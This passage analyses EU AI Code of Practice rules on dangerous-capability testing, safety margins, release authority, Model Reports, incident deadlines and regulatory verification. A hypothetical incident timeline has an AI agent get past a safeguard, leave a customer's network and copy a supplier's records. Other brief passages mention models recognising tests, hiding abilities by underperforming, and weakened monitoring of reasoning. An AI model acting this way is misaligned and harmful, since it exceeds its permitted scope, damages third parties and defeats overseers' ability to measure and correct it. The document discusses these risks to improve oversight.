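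A company may go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The company makes the decision itself and justifies it to the AI Office in a Model Report, which covers the risks and safeguards of one model.

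### What makes two results comparable

If one developer reports that its model solved 38 percent of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 52 percent, the second model may be more dangerous, or its testers may have given it a better debugger.

Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to what the model does elsewhere) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result with the same materials). Two companies' tests can meet all three requirements and still not be comparable, because they may measure different things. To compare their results, the companies have to agree on at least six conditions.

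| Condition | What the Code requires or suggests | What developers would still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Keep test material out of the training data, and document how the test differs from real conditions | Which tasks to use, and who keeps them secret |
| Tools | Match the software and tools that users are likely to have | A common list, such as a web browser, a terminal and a debugger |
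| Effort to draw out abilities | At least match what relevant attackers could do | How skilled the attackers are, and how long testers should try |
| Attempts | Provide enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs | The number of attempts at each task, and a spending limit |
| Grading | Inspect what the model did, and guard against bias among human graders | What counts as solved, and how to treat partial successes and refusals |
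| Uncertainty | Use large enough samples and measure statistical significance | Which interval to report, and how to calculate it |

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its result. Suppose a model solves a task on 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Whether 5 or 64 percent is the fairer figure depends on the scenario. A hacker can usually run an exploit and see whether it works, and so can easily make 20 attempts. Someone following instructions for a biological weapon may find it slow and expensive to learn that a step has failed.

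The effort condition is the hardest to agree on because it depends on the imagined attacker. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft already describe one kind of attacker quite precisely, as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The AI Office could write similar descriptions for misuse, so that testers would know whether to match a casual individual or a well-funded gang. For time, the Code already describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

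Companies also have to test the same kind of model version. Appendix 3 asks them to give testers access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. A score from that version shows what the model can do, while a score from the public version also reflects how well the safeguards work. Both scores are useful, but they shouldn't be compared directly.

Companies can agree on a common report format more easily than on a common test. In October 2026, GovAI recommended that companies report in a standardised format how much their models help people with dangerous biological work, how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and what response follows when a model reaches each capability threshold. With such a format, readers could see that the 52 percent result was obtained with a better debugger, even if the two companies never agreed on which debugger to use.

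The industry has started to develop a shared vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* classifies the tests that developers run before release. Common names make it less likely that people will mistakenly compare different kinds of test, but tests of the same kind can still differ in difficulty.

### One score, two verdicts

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have equally capable models. They run the same 200 cyber tasks under the same conditions, and each model solves 76 of them, or 38 percent. Both developers have decided that the unacceptable tier starts at 50 percent.

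The 200 tasks are only a sample of what an attacker might want to do, so the score depends partly on luck. The standard formula for a 95 percent interval gives

38% ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200) = 38% ± 6.7 percentage points,

or about 31 to 45 percent. Developer A compares the upper bound, 45 percent, with the limit and releases its model. Developer B also starts from the upper bound but adds 10 points for abilities that the test may have missed. It gets 55 percent and does not release.

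The interval covers sampling error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The 10 points allow for testers failing to get the best out of the model, an error that running more tasks in the same way wouldn't reduce. Since companies following the Code must take missed abilities into account, A would have to explain why it added nothing for them. It might show that its staff had spent months training the model to do well on such tasks. B would have to explain why it chose 10 points and not 3 or 20.

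A model can solve up to 86 of the 200 tasks and still pass under A's rule, but only up to 66 under B's. A would therefore sell a model that solves between 67 and 86 tasks, and B would not.

A shared rule would remove the disagreement, but the verdict would depend on the rule:

| Rule that both developers follow | Figure compared with the 50% limit | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 38% | Release |
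| Score plus 10 points | 48% | Release |
| Upper bound | 45% | Release |
| Upper bound plus 10 points | 55% | Do not release |

The instruction "add a margin of 10 points" is incomplete, because a company that adds the points to the score reaches the opposite verdict from one that adds them to the upper bound.

The shared rule would also need a minimum number of tasks. If A had tested its model on only 50 tasks and the model had solved 19, the score would still be 38 percent, but the upper bound would be about 51 percent and A would not have released it. Comparing the upper bound with the limit rewards a company for running a larger test, whereas comparing only the score does not.

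Developers could base the allowance for missed abilities on the accuracy of their past assessments, which the Code mentions as something the margin should reflect. For each earlier model, they could compare the score before release with the best score anyone got from that model in the following six months. A shared rule could set the allowance at the largest of the last three gaps, so gaps of 6, 9 and 10 points would give an allowance of 10 points. The allowance would then grow after a bad miss and shrink as testers improved.

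Developers also need a shared rule for counting refusals. Suppose that 30 of the 124 tasks that each model did not solve were refusals. If developers count these as failures, the score is 38 percent. If they leave them out, the score is 76 out of 170, or 45 percent. If they count them as successes, on the theory that the model could have done the task but declined, the score is 106 out of 200, or 53 percent, which is over the limit even without a margin. As Martino Lena points out, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what Astra could do. That is the cautious choice, though developers can avoid most of the problem by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses.

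If A and B used the same conditions, treatment of refusals and margin, they would always reach the same decision on a model with the same results. They would also agree if they shared a bad rule. For example, if both looked only at the bare score, both would release their models, and their agreement would not be evidence that the models were safe.

The weak point is the 50 percent limit, because a test score doesn't measure harm. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step half the time completes the whole attack on about 3 percent of its attempts. At 80 percent a step, it completes the attack on about 33 percent. An increase of 30 points on a test of single steps therefore makes the whole attack more than ten times as likely to succeed. In this case, the limit may be stricter than necessary, since a model that scores 50 percent would rarely complete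 the attack. But if a skilled person takes over whenever the model gets stuck, a model that scores 30 percent could already save an attacker weeks of work, and the same limit would be far too lax.

Experiments could narrow this down, for instance by having people attempt realistic attacks with and without the model. But they would not determine how much additional harm is tolerable, which is a political question as much as a technical one. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. It puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first, ahead of powers to get access to models and to stop them.

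### Two gaps the AI Office tried to fill

At a meeting with signatories on 27 March 2026, the AI Office addressed two parts of the risk assessment that companies find hard to do alone. It wanted to combine their anonymised forecasts of future risks into an industry-wide picture, and to develop scenarios for harmful manipulation.

The forecasts come from the Code, which requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the Code expressly allows it to draw on estimates produced with other providers. A pooled forecast would help the Office plan, since one company's date is a poor guide to when such models will become common.

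There is more than one way to pool the forecasts. Suppose three companies put their own chances of reaching a dangerous cyber tier within a year at 20, 50 and 70 percent. The average is 47 percent. But the Office probably cares more about the chance that at least one of them does, which is at least 70 percent, and 88 percent if the three outcomes are independent. It would need to publish the right figure, or at least label clearly which one it is publishing.

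The companies would also have to forecast the same event. If one company's tier begins with automated attacks on ordinary businesses and another's with attacks on hardened critical systems, the average of their dates has no clear meaning. The Office could avoid this by defining a few reference capabilities just for the forecasts, without changing any company's tiers. If it kept the individual forecasts, it could later check which companies had been too optimistic. A company might give a later date than it believed if it expected an early one to attract inspectors, and with so few developers, it would be hard to keep the forecasts anonymous.

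The Code treats manipulation as a specified risk, so every signatory with a model in this category needs measurable tiers for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, records that Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework. But manipulation has no equivalent of a working exploit to show that a model has succeeded. People change their minds for many reasons and persuade one another without AI, so it is hard to tell how much a model contributed.

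A scenario makes the risk easier to test. Suppose a political group uses a model to hold personal conversations with 100,000 undecided voters in the three weeks before an election. If the conversations win over 3 percent of them and ordinary leaflets would have won over 1 percent, the model adds 2,000 votes. A company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to talk to the model or read a leaflet, then comparing their views before, just after and a month later to see whether the effect lasts. The company would choose a topic less sensitive than a real election and explain the experiment to the volunteers afterwards.

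That test would reveal little about a model that slowly misleads a minister who consults it every day. The Code draws particular attention to persuasion over many exchanges and to people who don't realise they are being influenced. A company that tested only single messages could find a small effect and conclude in good faith that the risk was low. Shared scenarios would at least stop companies from leaving out the difficult cases by accident.

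It is unclear what became of either effort. Neither of CADE's two reports on the signatories' July meeting mentions forecasts or manipulation scenarios. The Office does not seem to have published a pooled forecast or a set of scenarios since, though it may be working on them with the companies in private. The usage data the Office discussed in July could help with both, for example by showing how often customers already try to run persuasion campaigns.

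### Fixed limits or companies' own criteria

The AI Office could in principle settle the dispute between A and B by setting the limit itself. A fixed number is easy to compare and hard to reinterpret under commercial pressure. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable, tie them to levels of risk, let outsiders enforce them, and notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also advises developers to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

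Without common numbers, comparing companies' frameworks takes a lot of work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. This is a reasonable way to judge documents, but it can't show which company would have stopped the model that solved 76 tasks.

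However, fixed limits quickly become outdated. If every new model scores above 50 percent within a year, the Office must either block them all or raise the limit, and companies will start to expect the latter. A limit can also become too strict, because a model that scores 60 percent may be fairly harmless once software makers have fixed the kinds of flaw in the test.

Companies can also train a model to get the score they want, which is high on an ordinary benchmark but low on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer whose model scored 52 percent could train it to fail tasks that resemble the test and leave similar abilities intact. This could happen without bad faith, if engineers kept adjusting the model until its score was low enough to pass. The Office could make this harder by having an outside body keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, but each replacement makes new models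 more difficult to compare with old ones.

A company that sets its own criteria can respond much faster. It can write a new tier the same week its staff discover a new ability, and it may know about dangers that no public test covers. It can also be stricter than any regulator would dare to be. But the company stands to lose revenue if its model fails. Developer A could get its model released without lying, just by deciding that an allowance for missed abilities was unnecessary, and plenty of sensible people in the company would have had reasons to agree.

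A workable compromise would fix the method of measurement and treat the limit as a reference figure that triggers scrutiny instead of an automatic ban. Every developer would run a small set of common tests and report the upper bound with the agreed allowance. A company whose result was above the reference figure could still argue to the AI Office that its model was safe, but would have to do so before release. Each reference figure could expire after perhaps a year, so that the Office would have to reconsider it. Companies would keep their own tiers for everything else. Developers could still train towards the common tests, but passing them would not exempt a company from satisfying its own criteria.

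In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed her public taxonomy as an alternative to fixed safety standards, which she is sceptical of because the technology moves so fast. The AI Office would keep a list of the points in a model's life at which a developer must make a judgement that science alone cannot. The list could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each company would place its decisions, and the principles behind them, under the relevant points. The Office would own this list, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy comes from the industry and classifies tests rather than decisions.

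She takes her examples from public documents. One is the treatment of refusals, and another is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the company had found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. Better measurement could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but not how much deterioration was acceptable. She also points to Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release and a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Either decision might have been made in good faith, but outsiders had no common record for comparing them.

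The proposal would help with A and B up to a point. The Office would see immediately that A had added nothing for missed abilities while B had added 10 points, and it could ask A why, but both verdicts would stand unless it then took action. Companies might also fill the list with legal boilerplate, as often happens with compulsory disclosures. The Office could discourage this by asking each company which alternative it rejected and what result that alternative would have produced. A would then have to write that its model would have failed with B's allowance.

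Over time, such a record could show which choices are ready for a common rule. If seven of eight developers compared the upper bound with their limit, the Office could make this the default and ask the eighth to justify its method. If their allowances for missed abilities ranged from zero to 25 points, the Office would do better to find out why before picking a number.

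## Assigning responsibility, keeping records and reporting incidents

A test result is of little use unless someone can act on it and others can check afterwards what that person did. Developer A could adopt B's 10-point allowance, run the common test correctly and still release a model that failed it, if nobody at A had the power to stop the launch. Commitments 7 to 10 of the Safety and Security chapter cover responsibility, record-keeping and incident reporting.

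### Who may stop a release

Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's chapter divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also describes one sufficient way to allocate them, but a company may choose another that suits its structure.

Suppose A has adopted B's rule, and its new model comes out at 55 percent against a limit of 50. The head of product thinks the allowance is excessive and wants to launch on Monday. Under the arrangement in the Code, the roles might look like this:

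| Responsibility | Who holds it at A | Task in this release | Can this person say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Examine how the executives reached their decision | Yes, by overruling them |
| Ownership | The head of product | Manage the risk, choose safeguards and lead the response to any incident | Yes, but a delay hurts this person most |
| Support and monitoring | The chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products | Carry out the risk assessment and challenge the head of product | Only if A's own rules require the officer's approval |
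| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Check whether the assessment followed A's Framework, and tell the committee | No, but the committee can act on the audit |

The last column is an interpretation, because Measure 8.1 does not give anyone an express veto. The Code forbids a company to proceed if the company finds the risk unacceptable, but lets the company decide whose finding counts. Similarly, "confirmed" in the Code means only that a document has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

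A good rule for A would be that the head of product and the chief risk officer must both agree to a launch, and that only the risk committee can settle a dispute between them, in writing. The model then stays unreleased while they disagree. If the head of product could overrule the officer, the model would be launched despite the officer's objection.

Authority also depends on resources. Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who has to ask the head of product for computing time may not get it for tests that could delay the product. Small companies may simplify the arrangement, for instance by making one board member mainly responsible for oversight.

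### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these rules. The study covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation, which examine the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of interpreting a rule so that it has a practical effect.

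The method of interpretation can change the answer. Suppose A's audit team reports to the head of product, a common mistake in organisations that add auditing late. Measure 8.1 requires the auditors to give assurance to the board or another suitable independent body, but does not expressly forbid the head of product from managing them. On a literal reading, A might comply. The surrounding text suggests otherwise, because Measure 8.3 lists sufficient independence for risk staff among the signs of a healthy risk culture. The rule's purpose settles the question against A, because a board learns little from auditors who report to the person they are checking.

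An outsider could detect the problem without seeing an organisation chart if, for example, the head of product edits audit reports before the board reads them, or the auditors' bonuses depend on the launch date. A long series of audits that never delayed anything would also be suspicious, although a very careful product team could produce the same pattern.

The report compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. In finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, describes an assessment of a firm's risk framework that is independent of both the business unit and the risk management function. Independence from risk management matters because auditors who helped write a risk assessment would later be checking their own work. The Code explicitly separates the chief risk officer from the product side, but is less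 explicit about separating the auditors from the chief risk officer.

The report turns its analysis into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The wording of the measure already suggests several questions that any such check has to cover:

- Which board committee or independent body oversees systemic risk?
- Which executives own the risks that their research or products create?
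- Does the executive who monitors those risks have any responsibility for research or products?
- Who gives the board assurance, and who else can change what the board is told?
- Does the Framework describe all of this, as Measure 1.1 requires?

A checklist makes it easier to compare companies with very different structures, such as a listed company and a start-up. But a company can answer every question correctly and still ignore its chief risk officer. The AI Office would learn more by also asking each company to describe the last launch that the officer opposed and what happened next.

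### The Framework and the Model Report

The Code's two main records, the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report, correspond to a rule and its application to one model.

| | Safety and Security Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, forecasts, trigger points for lighter tests, and who is responsible | A description of the model, test results, safeguards, and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable |
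| When the AI Office gets it | Within five business days of internal approval | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| When the company must review or update it | A review every 12 months, or earlier if the company has reason to doubt the Framework or its own adherence | When something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
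| What the public sees | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A summary on the same condition, with the main results and safeguards |

Neither record needs the AI Office's approval before a launch. A company can use the extra 15 business days only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it first sends the Office its reasons for proceeding and any information that changes the wider risk landscape. Even so, a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results. This order would be very unusual in medicines regulation, but the Act doesn't set up a licensing system.

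The Model Report has to include the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. This is perhaps the most useful part of the report, because the company commits in advance to what would change its mind. The company also has to describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples would probably reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If testers wrongly graded 20 percent of the answers, five samples would have a 67 percent chance of including at least one wrongly graded answer. If they wrongly graded 5 percent, the chance would be 23 percent. The Office can ask for more samples, and 60 would raise that chance to 95 percent.

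Records are much weaker evidence when they are written after the decision. Under Measure 10.1, a company keeps track of its key decisions but need not collect the information in one place until the Office asks for it. This saves paperwork, but it also makes it easier to produce a tidy account months later, when the writer knows how the launch turned out and has forgotten the doubts. Typical signs of such an account are a justification dated after the launch, no mention of any option the company rejected, or a risk tier that changed the same week the test results arrived.

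The Code's transparency chapter requires companies to check their model documentation for quality and protect it from unintended alterations (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text). Commitment 10 has no such rule for safety decisions. A shared protocol could require companies to write a one-page decision note before each launch and keep it in a system that preserves earlier versions.

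Confidentiality limits what anyone outside the Office can do with these records. The Office gets the Framework unredacted, and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public summary leaves out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. Under their original rules, A and B could both publish "cyber risk is acceptable after an appropriate safety margin", and only the Office would know how much their margins differed.

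This also makes marginal-risk clauses harder to use honestly, because a company can't see a competitor's full report to confirm that the competitor has weaker safeguards. The Office must keep the reports confidential, but it could probably publish how many companies add an allowance for missed abilities and the range they use, which would reveal little about any particular model.

### Monitoring after release

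Pre-release tests depend on assumptions about how people will use a model. The usage data that the AI Office discussed with signatories in July 2026 can show whether those assumptions were right. According to CADE, the data can also contribute to the risk assessment.

Suppose A tested its model on the assumption that an attacker would make about 20 attempts at a target, and its Model Report names heavier use as a condition that would undermine the safety argument. Three months after the launch, A's logs show a group of accounts making 200 attempts at each target. If the model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, and these are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 18 to 87 percent. The finding should then reopen the assessment:

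1. The monitoring team records the finding and tells the chief risk officer.
2. The officer compares it with the conditions in the Model Report and finds that one of them has come true.
3. A repeats the full risk assessment, reusing any parts that are still valid.
4. If the risk is no longer acceptable, A restricts the model or adds safeguards, such as a cap on repeated attempts, and assesses it again.
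5. A approves an updated Model Report and gives it to the AI Office within five business days.

If a company changes its model, the Code requires it to complete the new assessment before the change reaches customers. For a discovery like this one, the company only "should" complete the update within a reasonable time. A common deadline of perhaps 30 days would stop a company from prolonging its study of an awkward finding until the next model replaced the current one.

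Usage data also has limits. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, 20 of which are serious attempts at an attack. A filter that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest will produce 18 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People have to sort them, so the number and skill of the reviewers matter as much as the filter. Usage data also mostly shows what people do with the safeguards switched on. A company that has published a model's weights may see almost none of its use, because other people run the copies.

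The Code therefore asks companies to consider other sources, such as user feedback, programs that reward people for reporting flaws, and public forums. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. If the evaluators follow the agreed rules, the company may not retaliate against them and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

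### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for signatories to meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
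| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code sets a longer deadline for reporting a death than for reporting a cyber breach. This is probably because a breach can spread to other victims within hours, while investigators may need time to find out whether a conversation with a model contributed to a death. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

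The Act's own definition of a serious incident is narrower. It covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (Taylor Wessing, 2025, on the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems). It does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue that it did not have to report a break-in that damaged nothing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report its July breach of Hugging Face but that future incidents may not be reportable.

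The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The company notes any of this that it doesn't yet know. The Commission has issued a template for these reports. It has also made clear that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

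In the following example, a customer of A uses an agent built on A's model to test the security of its own network. Day 0 is a Wednesday.

| Day | What happens | Why it matters under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | The agent leaves the customer's network through a badly configured server, breaks into a software supplier and copies client records. | A doesn't know, so no deadline is running. |
| 0 | The supplier sends A evidence that points to its model. A saves its own logs and suspends the agent. | The five-day period begins. |
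| 2 | A's engineers confirm that the agent got past a safeguard that should have stopped it. | A report on critical infrastructure would have been due today. |
| 5 | A sends the initial report and states that it does not yet know the root cause. | This is the deadline for a cybersecurity breach. |
| 8 | A withdraws the version with unrestricted internet access and starts a full reassessment. | The incident has undermined A's reasons for accepting the risk. |
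| 33 | A sends an intermediate report with what it has learned. | Unresolved incidents need an update at least every four weeks. |
| 44 | A finishes the reassessment, installs a tested fix, helps the supplier to notify its clients and approves a new Model Report. | The incident now counts as resolved. |
| 51 | The AI Office has the new Model Report. | A had five business days after approving it. |
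| 104 | A sends the final report, with the root cause and any related patterns in its monitoring data. | The limit is 60 days after the incident is resolved. |

The example would be harder if A learned on day 3 that the break-in had also permanently disabled part of a power grid's control system. The two-day period runs from the day A became aware of its model's involvement in the incident, so on a literal reading A would already be late. A could argue that the disruption was a new incident, but it would do better to report immediately and make that argument afterward.

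A company's judgement also heavily affects when it becomes "aware" of an incident and when it treats the incident as resolved. A company that doesn't look for incidents may never become aware of them, so Measure 9.1 calls for signatories to review media and police reports, research and incident databases, and to tell users where they can report problems. The definition of a resolved incident requires the company to have dealt with the related systemic risks as well as the immediate harm, so repairing the one server in the example would not be enough. The company must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years.

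A and the AI Office may still be the only ones to learn from the incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU system requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The paper recommends both, along with rules on what data companies must preserve and checks on whether they carried out their planned fixes.

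### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. If an expired password had stopped A's agent at the supplier's login page, the same server and the same safeguard would have failed, but A would not have had to send an incident report. The AI Office might still hear of it, because near misses can be grounds for reviewing a Framework or updating a Model Report, and a final incident report includes any related data on near misses. But all of this depends on A deciding that the event was important enough.

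An empty list of near misses is a sign of trouble if a company's logs contain many failed safeguards. Counting every refused request as a near miss is the opposite error, because it would make the useful cases hard to find. A workable definition of a near miss might cover events in which at least one safeguard failed and only luck or the last remaining barrier prevented the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 even on what an AI "incident" is, and its own working definition includes near misses.

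Sharing near misses matters most for failures that each company rarely sees. If a type of failure happens at each of eight companies once every two years on average, one company has about a 39 percent chance of seeing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of the eight sees it that year is 98 percent.

Aviation learned from a 1974 crash that airlines need to share incident reports. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

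The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, alerts the people who can fix urgent hazards and publishes reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system but generally can't use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days.

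The separation between NASA and the FAA would be worth copying. The AI Office can fine the companies that would report to it, so a body without enforcement powers would probably receive franker accounts. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. This protection should not cover failures that a company already had to report, or it could escape a penalty by filing a protected report instead.

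Anonymous reporting would work poorly in frontier AI because there are so few developers. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name or flight number could come from almost any of them. A detailed account of a model's escape from a test environment might identify the developer, and it might also teach an attacker how to repeat the escape. Full reports would therefore have to go to a small group of security staff, with a shorter warning for everyone else. Individual engineers could also report incidents, as pilots do, but they would need protection from both their employers and the regulator.

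The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among some developers to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Meta is a party to it but is not in the Signatory Taskforce. The institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a warning like United's would now reach a competitor.

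At a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that the pilot would be voluntary, cover near misses as well as failures, and start with shared categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow, but set no timetable.

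## Checking whether developers follow the protocol

The AI Office gets most of its information about a model from the company that built it. The company writes the Framework, the Model Report and any incident report, and decides what goes into them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, for instance about test results and computing power.

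Suppose developer A runs its cyber test four times before a launch. The model scores 38, 44, 47 and 52 percent, against a limit of 50 percent, and A includes only the 38 percent score in its Model Report. The table lists the available checks from least to most intrusive.

| Check | What it could reveal about A | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A's own Model Report | A gap in A's argument, or a method that doesn't match A's Framework | The three runs that A left out |
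| External evaluator | A score well above 38 percent | The reason for the difference, and anything outside the agreed test |
| Request for information (Article 91) | All four runs, if the Office asks for every run and A answers truthfully | Problems that nobody thought to ask about |
| Evaluation by the AI Office (Article 92) | What the model can do, and perhaps traces of the other runs on A's systems | Abilities that the Office's testers fail to bring out |
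| Required measures (Article 93) | Whether A can fix the problem, if the Office tests the model again | Any breach that the earlier checks missed |

A's own report is the weakest check, but it is still useful. If A committed to four runs in its Framework and reported only one, the Office would have reason to ask about the other three. The report also puts A's account on record at a particular date, so later evidence can contradict it.

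### External evaluators

The Code requires companies to have independent outsiders test a model, in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early for testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which for A could mean a larger safety margin.

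A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could make its search for an outside evaluator fail by offering too little time or money. Since the company has to justify in its Model Report why it didn't use one, the Office can ask for the call for applications, the terms the company offered and the applications it received.

To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. Few organisations meet all these conditions for biological weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

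Evaluators' findings depend on how much access they have to the model. The first level of access is a version with few safeguards. If evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, they may see that it has recognised the test as a test. If they can train the model further, it is harder for the model to hide an ability by underperforming. But each level of access exposes more of the developer's secrets, and a stolen copy of a version without safeguards would itself be dangerous.

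If an evaluator repeated A's 200 tasks and got 49 percent, chance alone wouldn't usually explain the 11-point gap. The evaluator still couldn't tell whether A had hidden its other runs or tested badly.

The company normally chooses and pays the evaluator, and evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this matters a lot. In Gujarat, India, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80 percent less likely than auditors whom factories had hired to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

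AI developers could similarly pay into a fund from which an independent body hired and assigned the evaluators. This would work less well than in Gujarat, because evaluators who design their own tests have more discretion than auditors who use a standard instrument. Random assignment also achieves little if only three groups are qualified. Even an evaluator who receives no money may depend on the developer for early access to its next model, and may soften a report to avoid losing it.

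The Commission can also appoint its own experts, under stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably wise, because many of the most experienced people learned by testing models for developers. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts about independence arise.

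### Formal requests and tests by the AI Office

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must include its purpose and legal basis, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office therefore has reason to formally request test results that A has already volunteered, because A can then be fined if it leaves out the three higher scores again.

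The wording of the Office's questions matters a great deal, because a developer can answer "What did the model score?" with a single number, such as 38, but not "List every run of this test, with its date, settings and score". Even careful wording won't help with a problem that the Office hasn't imagined.

The next step is for the Office to test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, and it can act if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Office demand extensive access, including to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state during a test. This access can match or exceed that of the company's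 own employees.

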